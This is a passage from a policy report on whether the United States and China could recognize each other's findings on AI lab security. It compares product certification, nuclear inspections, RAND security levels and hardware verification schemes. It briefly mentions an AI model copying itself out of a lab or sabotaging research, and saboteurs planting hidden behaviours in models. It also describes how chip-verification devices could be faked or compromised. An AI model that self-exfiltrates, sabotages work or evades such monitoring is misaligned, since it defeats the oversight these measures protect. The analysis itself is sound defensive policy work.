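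Another laboratory can also repeat the test. If a Chinese report gives a casing temperature of 60°C, an American laboratory can heat another sample and measure it. A manufacturer may still cheat by submitting an unusually good sample, which is one reason certifiers inspect factories. But a firewall, unlike a casing, faces attackers who look for cases the tester overlooked, so one that passed every test yesterday may fail today against a method nobody had tried.

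States can withdraw even this kind of acceptance. In May 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission voted to stop recognizing test laboratories controlled by the Chinese government for its approvals of electronic equipment, although much of their work is measuring radio emissions.

IECEE has extended its work to cybersecurity, according to the Serbian institute, so China and the United States already belong to a recognition system that covers some security testing. But neither necessarily accepts the other's cybersecurity results, because each certification body takes part only for particular standards.

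### Certificates for managing security

A certificate under ISO/IEC 27001 covers an organization instead of a product. Under the standard, the organization identifies its information security risks, chooses measures against them, assigns responsibility and checks whether the measures work. An auditor examines documents, interviews staff and samples records, but does not normally try to break in. The organization decides which offices or services the certificate covers.

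Acceptance of certificates across borders depends on a chain of supervision. A company hires a certification body, and a national accreditation body checks that certifier's competence. Accreditation bodies assess each other under an international arrangement long managed by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). China's accreditation body, CNAS, and its American counterpart, ANAB, have both taken part. In principle, a certificate issued under Chinese accreditation should be as credible in the United States as one issued under American accreditation.

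The arrangement creates little legal obligation for American customers. A bank in Chicago that asks its suppliers for ISO/IEC 27001 certificates can accept a Chinese-accredited one, insist on a certifier it knows, or send its own auditor. Federal agencies have separate requirements. For example, a programme called FedRAMP assesses the cloud services they buy against American government controls, so an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is not enough, whichever country it comes from.

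It is unclear how often private American customers accept certificates from Chinese-accredited certifiers. A customer buying routine services may never check who accredited the certifier. One worried about Chinese state access would learn little from the certificate, because a company can manage security well and still have to obey its government. Formal equivalence between accreditation bodies is therefore weak evidence that Americans rely on Chinese findings for sensitive systems.

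Sanctions can also override the arrangement. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, IAF's *Additional statement regarding sanctions relating to the situation in Ukraine* told members not to violate national, international or American sanctions. An accreditation body could lose its membership if a certifier it had accredited served a sanctioned organization. IAF, a private international association with members from rival countries, thus required all of them to respect American sanctions. A Chinese company under American sanctions could therefore find it hard to get an internationally accepted certificate, however well it managed its security.

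### Inspecting a rival's nuclear weapons

New START, a treaty the United States and Russia signed in 2010, required each country to declare its long-range missiles, bombers and launchers, and allowed the other to check the declaration with up to 18 inspections a year. Neither country would have accepted a certificate from the other as sufficient proof of how many nuclear missiles the other had.

The inspectors named the site only after they had arrived in the country, which left the host little time to hide anything. At a missile base, the host told them how many warheads each deployed missile carried. They then picked a missile, and the host opened its front section so they could count the warheads. Each side also used serial numbers on missiles and bombers to match what it saw with what the other had declared.

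The host could cover the warheads, provided the inspectors could still count them. Only their number mattered under the treaty, and a close look at their shape or design might have revealed military secrets. If the host said a covered object was not a nuclear weapon, inspectors could check with radiation detectors. Both governments had agreed on the equipment and procedures in advance, so the host knew what a measurement would reveal.

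Besides inspections, both sides used satellites to count each other's silos and watch each other's submarine bases, and the treaty forbade interfering with those satellites. Satellite images did not show how many warheads a missile carried, but a government that lied about its launchers risked exposure even when no inspector was present. A buyer who suspects that a security certificate is false has no equally independent way to check the evaluator's work.

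Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from its sites, arguing that Western restrictions on visas and flights prevented its own inspectors from working in the United States. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, though Moscow said it would keep to its limits on weapons. The treaty expired in February 2026. Its technical procedures had worked for about nine years, but they could not continue once political relations broke down.

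### International nuclear inspectors

States can also assign tests or inspections to a body that neither side controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to bombs. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements. They also seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces for traces of material that can reveal undeclared work.

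Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's "managed access" rules, a country may cover equipment or limit a visit to protect commercial secrets and information that would help others build weapons, but it must still allow inspectors to answer the question that brought them there. In 2004 Brazil would not let inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende uranium enrichment plant, which it said contained proprietary technology. The agency eventually accepted a limited view that still allowed it to account for the uranium.

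China and the United States both admit IAEA inspectors, but as recognized nuclear powers they do so voluntarily. Each gives the agency a list of civilian facilities it may choose to inspect and leaves its military sites off. These inspections show that both governments can tolerate foreign inspectors, but not that they would admit them to the places they most want to protect.

Argentina and Brazil had both developed uranium enrichment in secret. In 1991 they created a joint agency that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. The IAEA also inspects both countries. Relations had already been improving for several years before 1991, so the agency probably reinforced that improvement more than it caused it.

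*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) applies similar reasoning to agreements on AI, arguing that physical access can often replace monitoring technology that is not ready yet. For instance, foreign inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. Like a warhead count, this would verify a narrow fact without requiring the host to reveal everything in the building.

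### Conditions for acceptance between rivals

These cases are useful for comparing what rival states demanded when the stakes differed. Pakistan can recognize an Indian certificate, and an American laboratory can use a Chinese report on a power supply, because a mistake would usually do limited harm. With nuclear weapons, a mistake could have been catastrophic, so each side insisted on checking for itself. Low stakes therefore seem necessary for accepting a rival's certificate but not for agreeing to inspections. Because the rivals reached agreement in every case, the cases cannot show how often rivals fail to agree under similar conditions.

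Limited disclosure matters in both situations. Safety laboratories learn little that an intelligence service could use, and nuclear inspectors had to work with some objects covered and some areas closed. States accepted inspections of very sensitive objects when inspectors could check a fact, such as the number of warheads, without learning the secrets around it. Disclosure is much harder to limit when searching source code for hidden functions, because the evaluator has to read the material the supplier wants to protect.

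A finding is also easier to accept if it can be checked again. Another laboratory can repeat a temperature test, and another inspection can count the warheads on a different missile. An ISO/IEC 27001 audit depends more on the auditor's judgement and the records sampled at the time, so a customer who doubts the result cannot reproduce it as easily.

Reciprocity matters more as the obligations become more demanding. Pakistan accepts Indian certificates although India accepts none in return, but it gives up very little by doing so. Russia cited unequal access for inspectors when it closed its missile bases to the Americans. Whether or not that was its real reason, unequal access gives a state a ready excuse to leave an agreement.

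A neutral body can spare a state from relying directly on its rival. IECEE and the IAEA do this, although New START worked without such a body. But a body's neutrality depends on the people who work for it. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked undercover on United Nations teams searching Iraq for banned weapons. This confirmed Iraq's long-standing accusation that inspectors were spying.

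## What a finding on AI lab security would have to cover

American and Russian inspectors could count warheads because their governments had agreed on what to count. Governments have no similar agreement about what makes an AI lab secure. If Washington or Beijing declared a lab secure, the other government would need to know what the finding covered, which attackers the lab could keep out, and how long the finding would stay true.

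### What a lab has to protect

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and whoever copies them has the model. A thief still needs chips to run it, but avoids the cost of training, which can reach hundreds of millions of dollars. The thief can also remove most of the model's safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) gave this as a reason to protect weights more strictly as models become more capable.

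Foreign governments therefore have some interest in a lab's security. If criminals stole a model from a Californian lab and used it to attack power grids, they could target Shanghai's as easily as Chicago's.

A finding would have to cover more than the place where a lab stores its weights, because most of the risk lies elsewhere. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organization RAND (2024), covers five settings: training, research, the lab's internal use, services open to the public, and copies that run on another organization's premises. It deals only with theft, but an attacker could also tamper with training data to give a model a hidden behaviour, or sabotage the computers that run it.

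*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for labs defending against the most capable states, covers more. It would have labs protect their weights, research, software, and the models' inputs and outputs. Outputs matter because a rival can train its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. A rival could therefore copy some of a model's capabilities through ordinary customer access, even if the lab guarded its weights perfectly.

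Research methods are even harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough. An evaluator can check who has permission to open a file, but has little way to confirm that no engineer has described a training method to a friend at another company.

### How a lab differs from a product

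A firewall certificate covers one fixed version of the product, but a lab keeps changing. In a single week it might hire engineers, change the software that serves customers and copy its model weights to a new data centre, and a finding from the week before would cover none of this.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) suggests combining periodic audits with continuous checks. It cites the example of the American nuclear regulator, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor. The paper discloses that three of its twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI labs and would profit from more auditing. The case for continuous checks is still sound, because labs change every day and an annual audit would miss changes made between visits.

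Evaluating an AI lab would also require a broader search than evaluating a product. A product's developer writes down its claims, and a testing laboratory checks them. But a thief needs only one way to reach an AI lab's model weights, and RAND listed 38 methods that could help, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. A forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server could defeat every other precaution. Evaluators would therefore have to look for things the AI lab had not declared, much as Russian testing laboratories search software for undeclared capabilities.

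A doubtful government also could not easily repeat the evaluation. It can buy the same model of firewall and test it at home, but it can examine a lab only if the lab lets its people in. If it relied on the first evaluators' report instead, the report would need enough detail for it to judge their work, and that detail would help anyone planning a theft. Gekker and colleagues propose using assessors with security clearances and showing different readers different amounts of information. That works better within one country than between two rivals, because neither would normally give the other's officials clearances.

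The government that receives the finding may also be the strongest attacker. A ministry that accepts a firewall certificate wants the firewall to work, because it protects the ministry's own network. But if Washington told Beijing that an American lab could resist the most capable states, it would be claiming that Chinese intelligence could not get in. Beijing would have little reason to want that to be true, and the most convincing way to check would be to try to break in. Both governments have reason to want the lab secure against criminals and terrorists, so a useful finding has to specify which attackers it covers.

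The lab's own government may also be a threat. RAND mostly assumed a foreign attacker when it analysed attacks by states, and it warned that weights would be much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services operate domestically. A certificate from such a government would be poor evidence that its own agencies had no access to the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's five security levels (SLs) are the nearest thing to a common scale. Each level is defined by the attackers a lab should be able to stop, and it includes the protections of the levels below it.

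| Level | Attackers the lab should stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, restricted access, software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders | Access software that makes copying difficult, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
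| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of weights even while in use, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users, protection equivalent to top-secret rules, eight layers |

RAND interviewed 32 experts and asked how feasible each method of attack was for five classes of attacker. It then generally assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level (SL) whose attackers could use the method that the measure was meant to stop. These levels differ from Evaluation Assurance Levels, which record how deeply a testing laboratory examined a product. An AI lab's security level doesn't depend on how thoroughly anyone has examined it, so a lab could meet SL3 without ever having been examined.

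RAND said the lists of measures were not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest state operations. Two honest evaluators could therefore visit the same lab and disagree about whether it met SL4. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and expected labs to need help from national security agencies.

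Thiergart and colleagues have since begun writing detailed requirements for SL5. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI labs to be capable of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. The task force is also building mock SL5 data centres with leading labs, according to MATS, a research training programme.

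The first draft, from March 2026, assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. To meet it, a lab would cut its most sensitive network off from outside networks and keep weights in enclaves that run only approved code. A physical limit on outgoing data would slow any theft, even if other defences failed. That limit might also make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites, so meeting the standard could slow a lab's research.

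The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. It also identifies the risk that an AI model might try to copy itself out of the lab or sabotage research, but it does not yet include measures specifically for that risk. The company's own chief security officer or site security manager would approve its buildings, though a foreign government would probably want someone else to approve them.

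### What labs say about their own security

Most leading developers promise to protect their weights. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that 11 company policies cover weight security. But these policies describe what companies intend to do, and companies rarely publish which RAND security level they have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker could offer only a personal estimate.

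Google DeepMind has adopted a version of RAND's scale. For models that could be seriously misused, its framework of April 2026 sets a standard called "Security Level 2+". According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in an AI risk newsletter, this standard is RAND's SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. RAND assigns those attackers to SL3, so "2+" could mean most of SL3 or only a little more than SL2, depending on the measures. According to the same analysis, the framework relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

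Anthropic uses its own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It introduced ASL-3 protections in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The security part of ASL-3 required strong protection against non-state attackers trying to steal model weights. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic itself decided whether it had met the requirement.

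Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company now thinks some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that the new policy recommends SL4 to the whole industry, and that Anthropic wants labs to guard against insiders, including the chief executive. If only one company kept to SL4, it might lose ground to less careful rivals. This gives labs a commercial reason to want common rules, and the same reasoning applies to countries.

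Anthropic publishes some evidence. An appendix on weight security in its first Risk Report, from early 2026, describes notable controls. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request an outside review of these reports and must approve the reviewers. The company still selects them, much as a product developer chooses its own Common Criteria laboratory. A review also does not have to include an attempt to break in.

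### American rules in late 2026

The federal body whose work is closest to AI lab security is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. CAISI tests AI models for security weaknesses and for dangerous abilities such as hacking, largely through voluntary agreements with developers, but it does not certify that labs are secure. NIST also publishes SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security measures. The SL5 draft builds on this catalogue, which does not specify how well an AI lab must protect its model weights.

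States have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders, but it sets no minimum level of protection. Developers must report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If foreign spies copied a model and kept the theft secret, the lab might have no duty under this law to tell the state.

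From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties to publish frameworks and report incidents. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. These audits could produce the first regular outside findings that a foreign government might ask to see.

A discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would be better placed than annual auditors to notice a new copy of the weights or a change in who had access. The draft had not become law as of early December 2026, and for now no American authority issues a finding on lab security that Beijing could recognize.

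### Chinese rules in late 2026

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, is working quickly on AI, but mostly on how people use it. In spring 2026 it launched an 89-member working group on AI security that includes Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, according to SESEC. The group's early proposals included two mandatory standards, one for AI services that imitate people and one for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The group is also the body most likely to write a Chinese standard for labs, and American companies have seats in it.

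No such standard seems to be close. SESEC's *National Standards Projects under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026) lists 84 unfinished projects, only two of which mention AI in their titles. One would grade the security of AI applications, and the other concerns AI and minors. No title mentions model weights or AI labs. This evidence is limited, because a general standard could include a clause on weights, and the list omits standards TC260 has already completed.

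The committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published in September 2024, lists theft of a model's parameters as a risk, but the document is only guidance. China's binding 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments of many services offered to the public, mainly because of concern about the content those services generate.

China appears to have no published rule specifically to protect model weights, but its general laws may cover them. The Data Security Law of 2021 covers any electronic record of information, and it imposes extra duties on organizations that handle data the authorities consider important. It is unclear whether the authorities consider weights important.

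The Multi-Level Protection Scheme is the closest Chinese counterpart to RAND's scale, because its basic standard, GB/T 22239, also describes the attacker that each protection level should withstand. Level 1 should withstand individuals with few resources, and level 4 should withstand hostile organizations backed by a state. But the standard covers information systems in general, so an assessor could follow it without asking how many copies of a model exist or who can export one.

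### The missing common text

The United States and China do not appear to share any standard written for AI lab security. They share more general ones, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI. But these standards let each organization decide how much protection is enough, so one certified lab might withstand a foreign intelligence service while another could stop only ordinary criminals.

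Some components have a common basis too. The SL5 draft requires network encryption devices to meet the American standard FIPS 140-3, which is based on an international standard, and TC260 is drafting its own requirements for cryptographic modules. Agreement on an encryption device would help, but it would not establish whether the lab had vetted the person who holds the keys.

RAND's levels would be easier to share than the SL5 draft because they describe attackers and types of protection, and depend less on one country's regulations. The draft borrows from National Security Agency (NSA) guidance and from US intelligence rules for rooms that hold classified information. A Chinese lab could copy much of the construction, but Beijing would be very unlikely to adopt a national standard that referred to the NSA, and Washington would probably be just as reluctant to adopt China's GB/T 22239.

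The United States and China would first have to write both a catalogue of security requirements for AI labs and a method for checking them. China and Russia already had both in the Common Criteria. Gekker and colleagues conclude that regulators still lack practical ways to verify compliance with AI security frameworks, including RAND's, so the United States and China would have no proven domestic method to copy.

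### When the weights are public

Many Chinese labs publish their models' weights, as do some American companies. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba have done so for many of their leading models, though Alibaba keeps some closed. Once anyone can download a model, guarding the lab's copy no longer stops others from getting the model, so RAND leaves such models out of its scale.

A lab that publishes its model weights still has secrets to protect. Its next model is worth stealing until it is released, and a thief might get it before the lab has finished testing it for dangerous abilities. The lab may also want to protect its training methods, which published weights only partly reveal. RAND considers such knowledge much harder to contain than weights, so the lab may be left with the assets whose security is hardest to certify.

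Protection against tampering becomes more important when a lab publishes its models. If a saboteur plants a hidden behaviour in a closed model, the company can withdraw the model once it finds out, but it cannot recall a published model from everyone who has downloaded it. Users can check that their copy matches the file the lab released, but this won't reveal whether someone altered the model during training.

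A foreign government worried about misuse would care most about a lab's decision to publish a model's weights. If the model could help someone build a biological weapon, publishing the weights would give everyone access to it without the need to steal them. A lab with closed weights has to show that nobody can take them, while a lab that usually publishes would have to show that it tests each model first, would withhold a dangerous one, and could keep that model secure. An evaluator can inspect the lab's tests and security measures but cannot verify in advance that the lab will decide to withhold a dangerous model.

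Publishing a model's weights makes the model itself easier to judge. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models whose weights were publicly available, and it needed no certificate from a Chinese authority to do so. But testing a published model doesn't show how well DeepSeek guards the models it has not released.

A lab can also change its release policy from one model to the next. A lab that has published the weights of all its models so far may never have needed strong protection for finished weights, so a finding based on that record would be of little use once the lab decided to keep a more capable model closed.

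## Whether the United States and China could recognize each other's findings on AI labs

Neither the United States nor China has an authority that issues findings on AI lab security, so recognition would have to start with a new agreement. There are three plausible views of what it could achieve. Sceptics think neither government will ever accept the other's findings about a lab. Optimists think the two could accept findings about threats they both fear, such as criminals stealing a model. Others would have both governments check specific facts together instead of relying on certificates.

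### Why neither side might believe a certificate

Sceptics can point to the fears that a rival's evaluators will issue false certificates or exploit what they learn. Both fears are stronger for an AI lab than for a firewall.

Washington would benefit if Beijing thought American labs were secure. Beijing might put less effort into stealing weights, and it would have weaker grounds for demanding that a lab slow down. Washington would get these benefits even if the labs were insecure, so it has a motive to certify insecure ones. Beijing would learn nothing from a certificate that Washington would give to secure and insecure labs alike.

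The certifying government might also be judging its own work, because labs may need help from its security agencies to reach the top of RAND's scale. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a scenario in which the American government itself runs the development of the most advanced AI. In that scenario, the government would be certifying the security of its own project.

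Theft is also harder to undo, because a lab cannot take back a stolen model, whereas a supplier can patch a flaw that a dishonest evaluator exploited. A state that abuses its access risks losing future cooperation, but a single theft might be worth more to it than years of cooperation.

Even if Beijing accepted a certificate, its acceptance might be little evidence that the lab was secure. If Chinese intelligence had already broken into the lab, Beijing would know the certificate was false but would have good reason to accept it anyway, because acceptance would make the lab less likely to look for intruders.

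Strong security may also make an agreement unnecessary for the United States. Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States might be able to govern the most advanced AI alone, at least for a while, if export controls preserved its lead and very strong security kept its model weights from spreading. China has little reason to help certify labs that would keep the United States ahead.

These arguments are convincing against the broad claim that a lab is safe from the other country's spies. They are weaker against narrower claims and hardly apply to reports of security failures. A government would embarrass itself by reporting that a model had been stolen from one of its own labs, so the other government would have some reason to believe it. Such a report could therefore be more informative than a certificate.

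### Threats both governments want to keep out

A narrower finding could be that a lab can keep its weights from criminals, terrorists and disloyal staff, which is roughly RAND's SL3. Both governments should want labs to be able to do this. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that small groups or even individuals could gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had, and says neither country would benefit. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, the Center's deputy director, Xiao (2026), argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

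The motive to overstate is weaker here. A government might still hide a bad result to avoid embarrassment or spare a company the cost of repairs, but that would leave its own citizens exposed to anyone who stole the model.

Each government could examine its own labs against an agreed list of requirements, without admitting foreign visitors, and send the other a short report with the date, the systems covered and the attackers considered. The receiving government could treat the report as evidence without being bound by it, much as OSHA's 1995 rules let American laboratories use foreign test reports.

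The reports would have to leave out defects, since spies could exploit the same weaknesses as criminals. A missing report would also reveal information, because foreign intelligence agencies would know to look first at a lab whose certificate had lapsed without renewal. The governments could reduce this problem by giving labs time to fix their defects before publishing results.

Including other states among the attackers would be harder. Washington would presumably want labs to resist Russia and North Korea, which Beijing may not want to name as threats. The two governments could describe attackers by skill and budget rather than nationality, as RAND does. But a lab that can stop a well-funded Russian operation can probably stop many Chinese ones too, so the two governments' interests would diverge at that level of security. Narrow recognition therefore probably cannot go far above SL3.

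If the two countries exchanged reports, the United States might learn less than China would, because many Chinese labs publish their weights.

### What joint verification would measure

Under joint verification, each government would rely on measurements it can check instead of the other's good faith. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, mostly to enforce limits on how countries train and use AI. None of these proposals is designed to show that a lab can keep thieves out.

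Scher and Thiergart consider how the two countries could locate AI chips, rule out large training runs and confirm that a test used the right model. Besides sending inspectors, they suggest locating a chip by having servers in known places send it messages and time its replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds would put the chip less than about 1,500 kilometres away. This gives only a rough location, and anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies from somewhere else.

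A data centre would keep records of what its chips did so that verifiers could rule out a large forbidden training run. Verifiers would check the records and work out whether the unexplained chip time was enough for such a run. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified records account for 7 million, at most 200,000 could have gone into a secret run. Verifiers could check the records by repeating some of the work, but they would need to do so in a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak the code.

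A simpler method is to limit the connections between chips. The chips in a group of 128 could exchange data freely with each other but would have only a slow link to the outside. The link would be fast enough to send answers to users but too slow for the group to join a large training run elsewhere. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but not to the code.

The two countries could test a model without copying it by using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that runs only approved code and hides the data from outsiders. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions soon but doubted that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

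Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combine such methods into six layers for checking compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Three layers are technical: security features built into chips, taps on the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and each country's own intelligence work. Each layer, if complete, should be able to detect violations on its own, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

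Another proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), would enclose each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a secure processor that could report what the chip had done or restrict what it could do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains how rivals might come to trust such a device.

| Mechanism | What it measures | What it reveals | Readiness, according to the proposals | Does it address lab security? |
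|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a site has and whether any leave | The site's equipment and layout | Ready, if the host grants access | No |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | A general location | Needs better-protected chips | No |
| Slow external links | Whether chips could join a large training run | Little about the code | Needs minor changes to existing equipment | Partly, since a slow link also delays theft |
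| Trusted execution environments | Whether a test used the right model | Test results, if the seal holds | Basic versions close in 2024, but perhaps not secure against states | Partly, since they can protect weights in use |
| Security features in chips | Records of what chips did | Only agreed facts, if the analysis stays confidential | Some features common, but with serious unsolved problems | Partly |
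| Network taps | Whether data between chips fits the declared work | Possibly very sensitive data, unless the device keeps it confidential | Needs more research, and new hardware for the strongest versions | No |
| Power and other sensors | Whether declared work explains the chips' activity | Physical readings, plus code and data for any repeated work | Unsolved technical problems | No |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know about violations | Whatever staff disclose | Closest to ready, but of uncertain effect | Not as proposed, though staff could also report security failures |
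| National intelligence | Whatever an agency can find out | Unknown to the country being watched | Already in use | Only for the country that does the spying |
| FlexHEGs | What a chip has done or may do | Only agreed facts, if nobody has tampered with the device | One version possible within two years, but international trust would take longer | Partly |

Some of these tools could support a finding on lab security, but none could establish that a whole lab is secure. A sealed processor may protect weights while a model runs, but not a forgotten copy on another server. Scher and Thiergart treat strong security mainly as a way to make monitoring possible. If weights cannot leave a data centre, monitors can see every use of the model by watching that one site. Because this monitoring would rely on the lab being secure, it would not prove that the lab was secure.

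Verification devices could also create new ways to steal secrets. A network tap inside an American lab might handle data that Chinese intelligence wants, and Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information. China would have similar worries about American equipment, and Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two US encryption standards.

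Their remedies for hidden backdoors include designing the device together and making each side justify every choice. Alternatively, each country could build its own processor to the same specification. Data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one processor would not be enough to compromise it. Both countries would still need to trust the case protecting the comparison, which might mean putting a Chinese case inside an American one or the reverse.

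Testing finished devices works better for enforcing limits on training than for preventing theft. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one device in 1,000. If an attacker slips *n* compromised devices into production and inspectors examine a share *p* of all devices, the chance of examining at least one compromised device is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the suggested rate, that chance is 63% if 1,000 devices are compromised. A country that wanted to hide a large training run would need to compromise many devices, so it would face a serious risk of exposure.

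Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a thief might need only one compromised device to extract a model. Inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of examining that device. Aarne and Petrie would also distribute devices to customers at random, so that an attacker could not aim one at a particular lab. But if the lab bought a tenth of all devices and the attacker compromised ten, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one reached the lab, and only about a 1% chance that inspectors examined any of the ten. Preventing theft would therefore depend much more on supervising production and on the strength of the device's case than on inspections.

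### A lab said to be safe from state attackers

Suppose Washington tells Beijing that the weights of an American model are safe from state attackers, including Chinese intelligence. A Chinese assessor would need at least six kinds of evidence to check this, and all of them would help someone planning to steal the weights.

| What the assessor would need | How it would help an attack | What Washington could show instead | What Beijing still would not know |
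|---|---|---|---|
| A list of every copy of the weights | It tells a thief where to go | A sealed list, with a few entries opened at random | Whether the list omits a copy |
| A map of all network connections | It shows the ways in and out | A jointly tested device that limits outgoing data | Whether another connection exists |
| Designs and code for the computers that hold the weights | Experts could search them for flaws for years | An open hardware design and proof that only approved code runs | Whether the design has undiscovered flaws |
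| Names and vetting files of people with access | It identifies people to bribe or threaten | How many people have access, and a demonstration that none can export weights alone | Whether several of them might conspire |
| Results of practice break-ins | Any success is a set of instructions | A Chinese attack on a replica that holds worthless weights | Whether the real site matches the replica |
| Records of past intrusions | They show which Chinese operations the lab noticed | Prompt notice of confirmed thefts | Whether a theft went unnoticed |

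To seal the list, the lab could add random data to each entry, calculate a checksum from the result and give Beijing only the checksums. Beijing could not read the entries from these, and any later change to an entry would produce a different checksum. Beijing would then choose a few entries for the lab to reveal, and the lab could move those copies afterwards. This method would show that the lab had not altered its list, but not that the list was complete.

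The limit on outgoing data is easier to verify. If the weights take up one terabyte and the device lets out 100 kilobytes per second, a thief using that connection would need about 116 days to copy them, which gives the lab time to notice. Engineers from both countries could test an identical device in a third country, then seal the one in the lab. A limit this low would suit a research network better than one that serves millions of customers.

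If Chinese hackers used their best methods on the replica, the Americans would learn how to stop them, so Beijing would probably hold those methods back. A failed attack would then show only that the replica could resist weaker methods.

With all six substitutes, Beijing could confirm several useful facts about the equipment it had seen, but not that the weights were safe from state attackers, because that claim covers every possible route of attack, including ones nobody has thought of. An American assessor at a Chinese lab would face the same problem. Washington could make a narrower claim that both sides could verify, such as that a particular connection cannot carry more than 100 kilobytes per second.

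### What it costs to refuse

Unlike a government that rejects a product's certification, a government that rejects a finding about an AI lab remains exposed to the risk. A ministry that distrusts a foreign firewall can avoid the risk by buying another one, though it may pay more or wait longer. If Beijing rejects an American finding about a lab, the lab keeps working, and anyone who steals its model can still use it against China. The United States is likewise exposed to risks from Chinese AI development, whether or not it accepts China's findings.

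Failing to agree on labs therefore has worse consequences than failing to agree on firewalls. This gives both governments a reason to try harder, but it does not make their certificates more accurate, and a government that badly needs reassurance may even be easier to mislead.

The threat of lost exports, which discourages false product certificates, would also be weaker. An American lab that sells nothing in China would lose no customers there if Beijing stopped believing its certificate. The two governments would have to create a penalty themselves, perhaps by linking recognition to market access or chip exports.

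The two countries would also have to decide what recognition would change. Recognizing a firewall's evaluation spares the supplier a second one, but no foreign government currently evaluates AI labs before allowing them to operate. Unless recognition led to a licence, a sale or a relaxed restriction, it would have little practical effect.

Much of the benefit of good security does not depend on recognition. If an American lab keeps criminals out, China is safer even if its government doubts the lab's security. Either government could publish its security advice or require stronger protection at home without waiting for the other. Recognition is most useful when one government will accept a limit on its own AI only if it is confident that the other's labs are secure.

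Members of the Recognition Arrangement can judge a certification body by its record over many products. The leading AI labs would provide too little evidence for that, but because there are so few, governments could monitor them continuously, which would be impractical for every certified firewall.

### What the two governments discussed in 2026

Official US–China talks on AI had lapsed before 2026. At the first meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

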